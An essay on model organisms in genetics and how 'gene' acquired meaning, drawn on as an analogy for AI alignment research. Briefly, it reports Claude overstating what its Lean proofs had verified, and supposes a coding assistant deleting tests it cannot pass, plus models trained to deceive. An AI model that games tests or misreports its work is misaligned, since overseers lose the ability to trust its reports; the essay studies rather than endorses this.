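Soares counted *logical induction* among MIRI's successes, though he did not expect AI developers to use it. It is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to do that. Unlike fly researchers, who shared even unfinished results, MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default, partly for fear that they would help people build more powerful AI. This made its later work hard for outsiders to judge, and Soares expected MIRI to lose useful feedback and collaborators because of the policy.

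*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which can be illustrated by comparing concepts to well-organised notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook that matches any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluids and on animal populations both explain differential equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the same material twice, so that material should have its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two sets of notebooks that are both close to ideal for the same questions must roughly correspond.

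A result like this could explain why a person and an AI might share a concept without learning it from the same examples, if they need to answer the same questions. Demski acknowledges that some information has no near-ideal arrangement and that the theory ignores how much computation an answer takes. He recommends testing the theory on many more examples to see whether it picks out the concepts that people find meaningful.

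More than seven years after Soares's post, the theory of agency was still unfinished. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026), Demski hoped that researchers might "soon" be able to characterise agency and alignment formally, in a way that still works when a mind changes its basic categories. Some people in the field have grown wary of how their colleagues talk about agency. *We are confused about agency* (2026) describes the title phrase as a sign of membership in the culture around MIRI. People usually offer the phrase as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematics is finished, and the writer, who is deeply involved in the research, is not sure that it is true.

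AI may now speed up the mathematics. In *What Comes with Cheap Math*, Demski (2026) describes working with Anson Berns and the AI model Claude on when people can justifiably trust AI. They use one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent an improving AI, and ask when the first should trust the second. Claude wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Several times, Demski's questions to Claude exposed big gaps between what it had claimed and what Lean had verified. Lean also can't check whether a model of the world is a good one, so Demski still sees human judgement as the bottleneck. Similarly, a computer could check every theorem about a formal definition of agency, but people would still have to compare the definition with clear cases of agents to find out whether it defined the right thing.

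## The view that an example needs a reason to generalise

On a third view, an example is worth only as much as the evidence that it generalises. A shared example lets people talk about the same thing, but it gives them no reason to think other cases are like it. Geneticists could agree about what counts as a gene in a fruit fly and still be wrong about genes in mice. People who hold this view can accept Kuhn's account of how Johnny learned to recognise swans. They also don't need the complete theory of agency that Soares wanted, because the evidence they ask for may be quite modest.

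Philosophers of biology developed much of this view while debating the narrower question of whether a fruit fly is a model in the same sense as a set of equations.

### Specimens and theoretical models

Fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped during the First World War. The marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predatory fish were proportionately more common just after the war than before it, and the mathematician Vito Volterra, D'Ancona's father-in-law, tried to explain why. Levy and Currie use Volterra's answer as their example of a *theoretical model*. Volterra imagined a simplified sea where predators and prey meet at random, the predators eat only one kind of prey, and the prey would multiply without limit if nothing ate them. If *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators, then

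*dV/dt = rV − aVP*

*dP/dt = baVP − mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *a* is the rate at which predators catch them, *b* is the rate at which caught prey turn into new predators, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of *m/ab* prey and *r/a* predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate *f* changes *r* to *r − f* and *m* to *m + f*, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. When fishing stops, the opposite happens, as D'Ancona had found.

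Volterra chose every feature of this imaginary sea and knew which ones produced the result. To apply it to the Adriatic, he had to judge whether real fish shared those features, above all that prey do worse with more predators and predators do better with more prey. Levy and Currie think people use theoretical models in general this way, building something to be analogous to a target and then comparing the two feature by feature.

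Morgan's group treated their flies, whether wild or bred in the laboratory, as a sample of the organisms they wanted to understand, not as something built to be analogous to them. Levy and Currie call such a sample a *specimen*. The group thought their findings applied to moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants. They could not have matched the fly to each of these feature by feature, because they were still trying to discover the relevant features, so they needed some other reason to believe that the fly was typical.

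### Three ways from one species to many

The safest way to find out whether mice have a gene discovered in flies is to look in mice. Molecular geneticists often do this by searching the second species for a similar stretch of DNA and then testing whether it does the same job. But Levy and Currie point out that the fly is then only a guide to what to look for, since all the evidence about mice comes from mice. Researchers also cannot examine the target directly if it is inaccessible or does not exist yet.

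A second method relies on what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how an electrical pulse travels along a nerve cell's axon, the long fibre that carries its signals. They worked mainly from experiments on the giant axon of the Atlantic squid. The pulse occurs because the cell's membrane becomes more permeable to sodium ions and then to potassium ions. Hodgkin and Huxley had not shown that other animals' nerves worked in this way, but physiologists already knew that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. Because of this rough similarity, Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same in all of them, although the exact numbers might differ.

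Biologists can also appeal to shared ancestry. The colossal squid weighs around half a ton and lives in the deep Southern Ocean, and nobody has measured how fast a live one uses energy. Rosa and Seibel estimated this in 2010 from smaller squid in the same family. If the relatives that biologists can examine share a trait, the common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid has probably kept it. Rosa and Seibel concluded that the animal needs too little food to be a fast hunter, and more likely floats and waits for prey to come within reach of its hooks.

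Levy and Currie think biologists reason in the same way when they extend results from flies to other sexually reproducing species. Shared ancestry gives them a reason to expect similarity before they have looked for it, because parents pass on most traits reliably. This reason is strongest for basic mechanisms, which are less likely to change during evolution because much of an organism's development depends on them. Biologists seldom know exactly how far a result extends, and they often avoid saying.

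Ancestry is less helpful for bacteria, which can acquire genes from unrelated bacteria as well as from their parents, making lines of descent hard to trace. Biologists also choose laboratory species partly for convenience, so the species they know best may be a biased sample. Animals with complicated life cycles, for example, are hard to keep and breed. *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* likewise complains that cost, convenience and custom usually decide the choice of animal in brain research. It concludes that many studies are a weak basis for extrapolation and recommends paying closer attention to comparisons between species.

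### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose toxicologists want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They can't test it on people, so they give it to rats, which develop tumours. This is evidence about people only if the chemical affects rats and people in the same way. But if the toxicologists already knew how it affects people, they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had made a similar argument against animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996).

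Steel replies that researchers can judge whether the target is similar to the animal without already knowing the answer. They first work out each stage of the mechanism in the animal. Then they compare the animal with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Toxicologists therefore had to decide which animal was the better guide to people. The mechanism has roughly four stages:

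1. Enzymes in the liver turn the poison into a highly reactive substance.
2. Other enzymes neutralise some of this substance, and the body gets rid of it.
3. What remains binds to DNA and damages it.
4. The damage causes mutations, which can lead to a tumour.

Rats, mice and people all produce the reactive substance. Mice neutralise it much more effectively than rats, which explains why mice are resistant. Human liver tissue is more like the rat's at this stage, so the rat is the better guide. Biochemists can find this out with enzymes from human livers, without poisoning anyone or following the process through to a tumour. Steel adds that if any difference at an early stage would also show up later, researchers need to compare only the later stage. The amount of damaged DNA, for instance, reflects both how much of the reactive substance the liver made and how much it neutralised.

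This reduces the circularity but does not remove it. Researchers still have to know which stages are likely to differ. In this case they had a good clue, because rats and mice neutralised the poison so differently. With a less familiar target, they might compare the wrong stage. They also have to assume that the stages they did not compare are similar, and the main reason to assume this about rats and people is that both are mammals. Levy and Currie classify Steel's method as a way of examining the target directly, but it also seems to depend on shared ancestry. Levy and Currie think critics such as LaFollette and Shanks have underestimated how much ancestry can contribute.

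Steel's method also requires a good understanding of the mechanism in at least one system. Toxicologists knew in some detail how a rat's liver processes aflatoxin. AI researchers usually know much less about why a language model behaves as it does, so they may be unable to list the stages they ought to compare.

### Whether an organism represents its target

Ankeny and Leonelli reject the sharp distinction between specimens and models. In their view, a model organism is a kind of model because researchers use it to represent other organisms, and the repertoire around it supports the inferences they draw from it. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, agrees that model organisms represent other organisms, but argues that this support is useful only once researchers have said exactly what they are inferring.

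Sartori compares a model organism to a treasure map. The map's legend explains how to turn marks on the paper into claims about the ground, but someone can follow it correctly, dig at the X and find no treasure. Biologists also need a legend, which Sartori calls a *key*. A simple key might adjust a drug dose for the difference in body weight between a mouse and a person.

Other keys are more complicated. The DNA in a cell folds into loops and clusters, and the folding affects which genes are active. In vertebrates, the main protein that forms the boundaries between clusters is CTCF. In flies, CTCF is present at only 28% of the boundaries, and other proteins are probably more important. Because the same protein can matter more in one species than in another, Sartori's key matches proteins that do the same job. A finding about the fly's boundary proteins then becomes a claim about whichever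 proteins form boundaries in people.

Sartori also argues that Levy and Currie exaggerate the contrast between organisms and theoretical models. Scientists can struggle to understand the behaviour of a climate model they built themselves, and biologists have bred and altered laboratory flies for a century. Statistics alone can't establish whether a fly is typical, because researchers first have to choose a feature and a class. The same problem arose with the horse and the word "blick". A fly may be typical of animals in how its chromosomes exchange pieces but not in how its DNA folds.

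Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, argue that an organism *carries* models, which researchers make by selecting and interpreting a few of its features, but is not itself a model. Their example is the ABC model of flower development, which biologists based on genetic work in thale cress and snapdragons. It involves three kinds of gene activity, A, B and C, in the rings of a developing flower. A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels, the parts that contain the ovules. The model leaves out the plant's roots and leaves, although the plant could not flower without them. Biologists can use the model to represent flower development in other species. On this account, Levy and Currie are right that a plant is not a model, and Ankeny and Leonelli are right that biologists use plants to represent other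 plants.

The dispute makes only a limited difference to extrapolation. Sartori's key specifies what a researcher is claiming about the target, but the evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as tests on the target or background knowledge about both species. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda leave the question of justification open, though they agree with Levy and Currie that ancestry is crucial when biologists choose an organism for a particular problem. None of them thinks that calling a fly a representation is enough to show that people are like it.

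Sartori's demand for precision is still useful. Suppose researchers find that a coding assistant deletes tests it cannot pass. They might expect other coding assistants to do the same. Or they might expect AI systems in general to cheat in whatever way their tasks allow, so that a system that writes reports would invent its sources. Evidence for the narrower claim may be very weak evidence for the broader one.

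### Neural networks as Krogh organisms

The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal in which they are most convenient to study. Krogh and Christian Bohr, for example, studied breathing in tortoises, whose windpipe divides high in the neck, making it easier to study each lung separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and colleagues (2018) distinguish such *Krogh organisms* from model organisms. Researchers choose a Krogh organism because one feature is unusually easy to study, often because it is extreme. They tend not to standardise these organisms or build lasting stock centres and databases around them, and they usually do not treat them as a basis for generalising.

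Hardalupas argued in a 2021 doctoral thesis, which the encyclopedia summarises, that deep neural networks used as stand-ins for human and animal minds are more like Krogh organisms than model organisms. A mouse shares an evolutionary history with related species, which gives biologists some idea of how far their results might extend. A neural network has no such history, so researchers have no principled reason to extend what they learn from it to any definite class of organisms or phenomena. Like a Krogh organism, it may still be very convenient for studying one particular problem.

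*Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019) calls the neural networks used in neuroscience "artificial model organisms" and points out that researchers can train thousands of them on one task and compare the solutions. If nearly all the networks solve the task in the same way, researchers have learned something about networks with that design and training, but they would need other evidence to conclude that an animal's brain solves it that way too. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, makes the related criticism that researchers who apply general-purpose networks with few theoretical constraints do not meet the conditions for scientifically representing a target.

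The squid case suggests that Hardalupas's comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Green and colleagues count the squid as a Krogh organism because physiologists chose it for its large axon, which made electrical measurements much easier. Hodgkin and Huxley still had good reason to generalise their result, because other physiologists had already found similar effects in many species. Researchers can choose a system for convenience and find out later how far the results extend. The same could happen with neural networks if somebody collects the comparative evidence.

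Alignment researchers usually want to extend findings about an AI model to other AI systems. The model they study is itself an AI system, so it can be a specimen of what they want to understand, whereas a network standing in for a human brain cannot. But "AI systems" is a very broad class, and membership in it is weak evidence that a model is typical. Levy and Currie consider reasoning from ancestry almost unique to biology, although linguists do something similar with language families.

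An AI model organism that researchers train to misbehave is more like the yeast in a 2012 experiment than like a specimen. Ratcliff and colleagues repeatedly selected yeast for larger size until the cells grew in clumps. They wanted to learn how multicellular life could have begun, and were not especially interested in yeast or its relatives. Levy and Currie therefore count the yeast as a theoretical model, even though it is alive. Some critics argued that peculiarities of yeast had affected the result, which would make it less informative about other organisms. People can raise the same objection to an AI model trained to deceive, because its deception may depend on how researchers trained it, and a system that became deceptive for other reasons might behave differently.

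### What would decide between the three views

The three views lead people to expect different things of the history of biology and of present AI systems. They divide on four questions:

- **Did shared examples or shared tests do the work in genetics?** If geneticists settled their disagreements mainly by breeding experiments, having the same flies was only part of their advantage. Alignment researchers would then need a comparable test for agency as well as a list of agents.
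- **How did biologists find out that an example was untypical?** Comparing more species may have been enough. If biologists needed a good theory to notice the problem, or noticed it only after decades, that would strengthen MIRI's case, because alignment researchers may not have decades.
- **Are any AI systems clear cases of agents?** The proposal to learn the concept from examples depends on this. People who put theory first can work on toy problems in the meantime.
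- **What could take the place of shared ancestry in AI?** Many AI models have similar designs and learn from much the same text, and some are modified copies of the same earlier model. Any of these might be a reason to expect similar behaviour. If none of them is good enough, researchers will have to examine each new system directly or find a theory that explains why a result should carry over.

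## How flies, bacteria and yeast gave "gene" a working meaning

Between 1909 and the 1980s, geneticists changed their minds several times about what a gene is and moved many of their most important experiments from peas and flies to a virus, a bacterium and two kinds of yeast. Throughout this period, they shared both organisms and tests for deciding whether two mutations were in the same gene.

### A name for something unknown

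Johannsen shortened "gene" from "pangene", Hugo de Vries's word for a unit of heredity, and dropped the theory that came with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Johannsen's experiments with self-fertilising lines of beans. Seeds within one line differed in size only because of their growing conditions, so a bean's size was a poor guide to what it would pass on. He therefore separated the *phenotype*, an organism's observable traits, from the *genotype*, its hereditary make-up. Geneticists could detect a gene only when a difference in genotype made a difference to the phenotype.

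Critics complained that such a gene was just a symbol, and that geneticists juggled with numbers and pretended to have explained something. Morgan (1917), in *The Theory of the Gene*, answered with Mendel's peas. When a gardener crosses a line with yellow, round peas and a line with green, wrinkled ones, and then breeds from the offspring, three quarters of the peas in the next generation are yellow and three quarters are round. If colour and shape pass on independently, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the peas should be both yellow and round, and the four combinations should appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. They do, so the hereditary material must contain at least two separate elements. Geneticists who knew nothing more about genes could still predict new crosses "on a purely mathematical basis", and Morgan thought this enough to justify the idea. He took much the same view of breeding experiments in his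 1934 Nobel lecture.

By 1917 Morgan was convinced that genes were real and lay in the chromosomes. But geneticists needed a way to count them. They could not simply count traits, because the gene for white eyes in flies also affects body pigment, fertility and chances of survival, and at least three different genes can make a chicken white.

Morgan admitted that anyone who assumes enough genes can explain anything, and he called this the greatest danger of the method. He wanted the same kind of evidence for each new gene as for the first ones. For example, Calvin Bridges crossed flies that had pale "eosin" eyes with a red-eyed stock, and some later descendants had eyes much paler than eosin. Bridges bred from these flies and showed that another gene was responsible. It had gone unnoticed in the red-eyed stock because it has no visible effect on red eyes.

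### Sturtevant's map

In 1911 Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, took home some of the group's breeding results and worked out the order of several genes on the fly's X chromosome. He published the map two years later in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*.

Morgan had noticed that some traits are usually inherited together, and proposed that their genes lie on the same chromosome. The traits sometimes separate because the two chromosomes of a pair can swap matching pieces before an egg forms, which geneticists call *crossing-over*. If the chromosomes can break anywhere along their length, a break is more likely to fall between two genes that are far apart. Sturtevant realised that he could use how often two traits separated to measure the distance between their genes.

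Yellow bodies and white eyes come from mutations in two genes on the fly's X chromosome. A female can have both mutations on one X and the normal versions on the other. Each son gets his only X from her, so his appearance shows which versions he received. Without crossing-over between the two genes, he has both mutant traits or neither. A son with only one mutant trait must have a recombined X. Sturtevant had results for 21,736 flies, of which 214, or 1.0%, were recombinants. He treated each 1% of recombination as one unit of distance, so these genes were 1.0 unit apart.

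He found 29.7% recombination between white eyes and vermilion eyes, 3.0% between vermilion eyes and miniature wings, and 26.9% between vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings. He could then work out the order by arithmetic. If vermilion lies between white and miniature, those two should be 29.7 + 3.0 = 32.7 units apart. If miniature lies between white and vermilion, they should be only 26.7 units apart. The flies gave 33.7%, so vermilion was in the middle. Measured from the yellow gene at one end, the positions were:

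- yellow body, 0.0
- white eyes, 1.0
- vermilion eyes, 30.7
- miniature wings, 33.7
- rudimentary wings, 57.6

Sturtevant built most of the map from recombination between neighbouring genes, so he could check it against the recombination he had counted between more distant ones.

| Pair of genes | Distance on the map | Recombination counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and vermilion | 30.7 | 32.2% |
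| White and miniature | 32.7 | 33.7% |
| Yellow and miniature | 33.7 | 35.5% |
| White and rudimentary | 56.6 | 45.2% |
| Yellow and rudimentary | 57.6 | 37.6% |

The moderate distances agree to within two units, but the longest falls short by twenty. Muller (1916) explains why in *The Mechanism of Crossing-Over*. Suppose three genes lie in the order A, B, C. If the chromosomes cross once between A and B and again between B and C, then A and C end up on the same chromosome, as they started. Someone who looks only at A and C sees no recombination, although two exchanges have taken place.

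The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let *p* be the frequency of recombination between A and B, *q* the frequency between B and C, and *d* the proportion of eggs in which both occur. The frequency between A and C is then

*p + q − 2d*

If the two events are independent, *d = pq*. For two short intervals of 1% each, the correction is only 0.02 of a percentage point, so the distances add up almost exactly. For the intervals from yellow to vermilion (30.7%) and from vermilion to rudimentary (26.9%), the correction is 16.5 points, which reduces the expected figure for yellow and rudimentary from 57.6% to 41.1%. Sturtevant counted 37.6%. For white and rudimentary, the same calculation gives 40.6%, and he counted 45.2%. Double crossing-over therefore explains most of the shortfall, though the fit is rough.

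Crossing-over events in two intervals are not independent when the intervals are close together. *Genetic Interference* gives Sturtevant's figures, in which crossing-over between yellow and white occurred in one egg in 69 when there was none between white and miniature, but in only one in 441 when there was. Because one crossing-over makes another nearby less likely, short distances add up even more closely than they would if the events were independent.

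Sturtevant could draw this map without knowing what a gene was made of, but he could have failed, because there would have been no reason for the frequencies to fit a line if genes were not arranged in one. Other evidence soon supported the map. Bridges studied rare daughters who had inherited their mother's recessive X-linked traits and none of their father's. He reasoned that they must have received both X chromosomes from the mother and a Y from the father, and he found the extra Y under the microscope. More recently, *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* compared early map positions, corrected for double crossing-over, with the positions of the same genes in the DNA. Plotted against each other, the two sets of positions fall almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

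### Same gene or different gene?

The map gave geneticists a practical test for whether two mutations were in the same gene. If the mutations recombined, they were at different places on the chromosome and so in different genes. Sturtevant mapped six factors to only five places, because two factors affecting eye colour had never separated.

Morgan and Bridges (1916), in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, add two further signs that mutations are versions of one gene. All the versions should recombine with a given other gene on the chromosome at the same rate. No fly should carry more than two of them, and a male should carry only one if the gene is on the X. The mutations for white, eosin and cherry eyes passed both tests.

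Morgan and Bridges also saw a weakness in the criterion. Yellow and white separate about once in a hundred times, but two genes much closer together might separate so rarely that nobody would breed enough flies to see it, and they would look like one gene. Morgan and Bridges conceded that breeding ratios alone could not distinguish the two cases, so they considered how the mutants had arisen. If white and cherry were mutations in two neighbouring genes, a female with one of each would have a normal copy of both genes and her eyes should be red, but they are not. Two genes could still explain this if one of the mutants had changes in both at once, but that is very unlikely when even single mutations are rare. So the test for "same gene" already relied on some theory about mutation.

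By the 1930s geneticists had a second way to identify genes. Cells in the salivary glands of fly larvae contain giant chromosomes with visible bands, which researchers could match to the genetic map. They saw that moving a gene to a new place sometimes changed its effect. Richard Goldschmidt concluded that there were no separate genes, only a continuous chromosome in which small and large rearrangements had different effects. Other geneticists did not accept this. But Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, argue that independent evidence about chromosomes let geneticists test assumptions that had been part of what they meant by "gene". When they had only breeding results, they tended to reinterpret any result that broke the rules.

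### Benzer divides the gene

Geneticists use the *complementation test* to find out whether two mutations are in the same gene. They cross two mutants, so that the offspring gets one mutated chromosome from each parent. If the mutations are in different genes, the offspring also gets a normal copy of each gene and looks normal. If they are in the same gene, the offspring has no normal copy of it and looks like a mutant. Similarly, a mechanic can make one working car out of a car with a dead battery and a car with no spark plugs, but not out of two cars with dead batteries. The test works only if one normal copy is enough, as it is for most mutations. The cross between white and cherry flies was a complementation test.

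In the 1950s Seymour Benzer applied this test and Sturtevant's to the same mutations and got different answers. He worked with T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*, using mutants with changes in a small part of the viral DNA called the rII region. The mutants could multiply in one laboratory strain of the bacterium but not in another, called K, whereas the normal virus could multiply in both.

For the complementation test, Benzer infected K bacteria with two mutants at once. The mutants fell into two groups, A and B. A mutant from group A and one from group B could multiply together, because each supplied what the other lacked, but two from the same group could not. So the region contained two units of function.

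To look for recombination, Benzer infected the other strain with two mutants from the same group, collected their offspring and spread them on K. Only a virus with a normal rII region could multiply there, and it left a clear spot in the layer of bacteria. In principle he could find one such virus among a hundred million, whereas Sturtevant's colleagues had to look at every fly. He found that mutations in the same unit of function often recombined. By 1961 he had located mutations at about 300 sites in the region, all in a line.

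Geneticists had expected the gene to be the smallest unit that could mutate, the smallest unit that crossing-over could separate, and the unit that did a job in the organism. Benzer proposed three words in place of "gene": *muton* for the unit of mutation, *recon* for the unit of recombination and *cistron* for the unit of function. Mutons and recons turned out to be as small as a single nucleotide, one of the chemical units that make up DNA, while a cistron is usually hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long. Recombination between two mutations therefore no longer proved that they were in different genes. In flies the mistake had seldom mattered, because crossing-over inside a gene is so rare that most experiments would miss it.

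Benzer's results did not show which of his units to call a "gene". Geneticists gave the name to the cistron and soon dropped the other two words. Griffiths and Stotz think geneticists made this choice partly because James Watson, Francis Crick and others had by then provided a chemical model of the gene. In that model, a cistron made sense as a sequence of nucleotides from which the cell makes one product. Without the model, the same results could have supported Goldschmidt's view that dividing the chromosome into genes was a mistake. Geneticists thus used a theory to settle what the word meant, but only after forty years of productive work without one.

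### Genes that control other genes

In the 1950s, most biologists thought that genes made enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. George Beadle and Edward Tatum had found good evidence for this in bread mould, where single mutations disabled single steps in making a nutrient. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, then found genes in *E. coli* that instead controlled the activity of other genes.

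*E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk. It needs a protein called permease to bring lactose into the cell and an enzyme called β-galactosidase to split it. A cell without lactose makes very little of either, but when lactose is available, production rises by a factor of up to about a thousand. Jacob and Monod wanted to know how the cell turned production on and off.

Jacob and Monod collected bacterial mutants and gave each one a second, normal copy of the lactose genes on a separate piece of DNA. This complementation test showed whether the normal copy could correct the fault, and whether the mutation affected both pieces of DNA or only its own.

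| Mutation | Cells with only the mutant copy | Cells with a normal copy as well | What this showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lacZ⁻* | Make permease but no working β-galactosidase | Make both when they have lactose | *lacZ* is the gene for β-galactosidase |
| *lacY⁻* | Make β-galactosidase but no working permease | Make both when they have lactose | *lacY* is the gene for permease |
| *lacI⁻* | Make both proteins even without lactose | Make them only with lactose | Normal *lacI* produces something that travels through the cell and turns off both copies |
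| *lacIˢ* | Make hardly any of either, even with lactose | Still make hardly any | The altered product of *lacI* turns off both copies and no longer responds to lactose |
| *lacOᶜ* | Make both proteins even without lactose | Still make them without lactose, but only from the piece of DNA that has the mutation | *lacO* is a switch on the DNA and produces nothing that can travel |

*lacI⁻* and *lacOᶜ* mutants look the same on their own, since both make the proteins even without lactose. Jacob and Monod could tell them apart only by adding the second copy. They concluded that *lacI* makes a *repressor*, which attaches to the DNA at *lacO*, the *operator*, and blocks the genes next to it. When lactose is present, the repressor detaches. They called the operator and the genes it controls an *operon*.

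Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod had already found evidence for a repressor in an experiment published in 1959. With no lactose present, they transferred normal *lacI* and *lacZ* genes into bacteria that had neither. The bacteria began making β-galactosidase within minutes but stopped after an hour or two. The natural explanation is that the new *lacZ* gene could work at once, while the repressor took time to build up. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 and found that it was a protein.

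*lacI* was a gene by the complementation test, although its product controls other genes and is not part of the machinery for using lactose. Jacob and Monod called it a *regulator gene*, to distinguish it from *structural genes* such as *lacZ*. Bacteria also inherit mutations in the operator, and geneticists can map them. But a normal operator on another piece of DNA can't make up for a faulty one, so the complementation test does not assign the operator to any unit of function. Whether it counts as a gene depends on which of the older tests a person prefers. *E. coli* turned out to be an imperfect guide to how far other species control their genes by operons.

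### A human gene in a yeast cell

Studies of cell division in yeast let biologists test an extrapolation directly. Around 1970 Leland Hartwell, in Seattle, began looking for budding yeast with faults in the cell cycle. A cell that cannot divide leaves no descendants to study, so he looked for mutants that grew normally at 23°C but failed at 36°C. He could keep them alive at the lower temperature, then warm them to see what went wrong. The size of the bud shows how far a cell has got through the cycle. Hartwell wanted mutants whose cells all stopped at the same stage, unlike those in an ordinary sick culture, which stop at all stages.

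By 1973 he and his colleagues had 148 such mutants. They sorted them into 32 genes with complementation tests, much as Benzer had sorted his viruses. One of these genes, *CDC28*, was necessary for the step at which a cell commits to dividing.

Paul Nurse, in Edinburgh, studied fission yeast, a distant relative that grows into a rod and splits in the middle. He found mutants that divided at about half the normal size, and most had a fault in a gene he named *wee1*. A rarer mutant had a change in a different gene, *cdc2*. Other mutations in *cdc2* were already known to stop cells from dividing. Since some changes to the gene prevented division and another made it happen early, *cdc2* had to help control when a cell divides. In 1982 Nurse, David Beach and Barbara Durkacz showed that *CDC28* from budding yeast could replace *cdc2* in fission yeast.

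The last common ancestor of yeasts and people lived around a billion years ago, so nobody could be sure that human cells controlled division in the same way as yeast. Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse tested this in 1987. They took fission yeast with a temperature-sensitive fault in *cdc2* and gave different cells copies of different human genes. When they raised the temperature, nearly all the cells failed to divide, but a few grew into colonies. Lee and Nurse recovered the human gene from these survivors and found that 63% of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in its protein matched those in the yeast protein.

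This was the complementation test again, with a human gene in place of a second yeast mutant. It was better evidence than sequence similarity alone, because proteins with similar sequences can have different functions. But Lee and Nurse had shown only that the human protein could control division in a yeast cell. Other biologists studied animal cells, and in 1988 several groups found that a close relative of the *cdc2* protein was part of the substance that makes frog eggs divide.

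### What the organisms did and what the tests did

The white-eyed fly best shows why shared examples matter. Morgan found the first one in 1910, and Sturtevant put its gene, *white*, at 1.0 on his map. Morgan and Bridges used it to work out when two mutations are versions of one gene. Later geneticists found flies in which the gene had moved next to tightly packed DNA, and used them to discover other genes that control the packing. Geneticists now know that *white* encodes a protein that transports pigment, as *Sophisticated lessons from simple organisms* explains. In that time, "gene" changed from meaning a place on a map to meaning a stretch of DNA with a product. Because geneticists had the flies, they could keep referring to the same gene, and they still considered *white* a gene after Benzer showed that genes could be divided.

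Flies also made the tests practical. Bateson, Saunders and Punnett had found in 1906 that some traits of sweet peas are inherited together, but the first map came from flies. Flies grow from egg to adult in ten days, and Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map* (2013) describes Morgan keeping hundreds of strains in quart milk bottles. But the map distances were reliable only if the flies were raised properly. In a crowded bottle the weaker mutants die as larvae, so counting the survivors gives the wrong recombination percentage. Morgan and Bridges recommended putting one female in each large bottle. They also set up crosses in different ways, so that a weak type appeared among the recombinants in one cross and among the non-recombinants in another, and the errors roughly cancelled out.

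But geneticists changed organisms throughout this period. Beadle began with the eye pigments of flies and moved to bread mould, which *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy* (Lewis, 1998) describes as better material for tracing chemical pathways. Benzer needed a virus because no one could breed enough flies for his experiments. These researchers took a way of testing with them. Hartwell could sort yeast mutants into genes without having worked on fruit flies, and a geneticist who knew only flies could have followed the reasoning. At each stage a test gave "gene" a precise meaning for the people who used it, even though no single definition covered every stage.

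On this evidence, the tests did more than the organisms to settle what geneticists meant by "gene". The organisms mattered most when a test failed. Sturtevant's criterion failed inside Benzer's rII region, and the complementation test could not classify the operator. Both times, geneticists still agreed on many examples of genes, so they revised the test and kept the word. People with different theories of agency would all need to be able to carry out a comparable test for "agent" and accept its results.

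### What "gene" means now

Griffiths and Stotz distinguish three present uses of the word, which developed at different times and now exist side by side.

The oldest is the *instrumental gene*, a factor in a model of inheritance. In 1918, for example, Ronald Fisher showed how to treat a trait like height as the sum of small, equal effects from many genes. His method doesn't require finding any of these genes. Evolutionary biologists still need a concept of this kind. George Williams defined a gene in 1966 as "that which segregates and recombines with appreciable frequency", which covers any inherited piece of chromosome that natural selection can act on.

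A *nominal gene* is a stretch of DNA listed in a database under a gene's name. It usually has the form molecular biologists came to expect in the 1960s: a sequence that codes for a protein, begins with a "start" signal and ends with a "stop" signal, with regulatory sequences nearby. This is the most practical meaning of "gene", because two laboratories that use the same name can look up the same sequence.

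Griffiths and Stotz call their third kind the *postgenomic gene*, which still serves as a template for a product, but in a more complicated way. A cell may cut up the RNA copy of a gene and join the pieces in different combinations to make several proteins, or it may make two products from overlapping stretches of DNA. Biologists usually count two overlapping genes if the products are very different and one gene with alternative products if they are similar. This leaves open how similar the products have to be, so equally reasonable people can divide the same DNA into different numbers of genes. Griffiths and Stotz conclude that genes are "things you can do with your genome".

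Whether a piece of DNA counts as a gene can depend on which of the three uses is meant. An *enhancer* is a piece of DNA that increases the activity of a gene, sometimes from thousands of nucleotides away. People inherit different versions of it, and these can affect their traits, so it is a gene in Williams's sense. Most databases don't list it as a gene, because the cell does not use it as a template for a protein. Jacob and Monod's operator raises the same problem.

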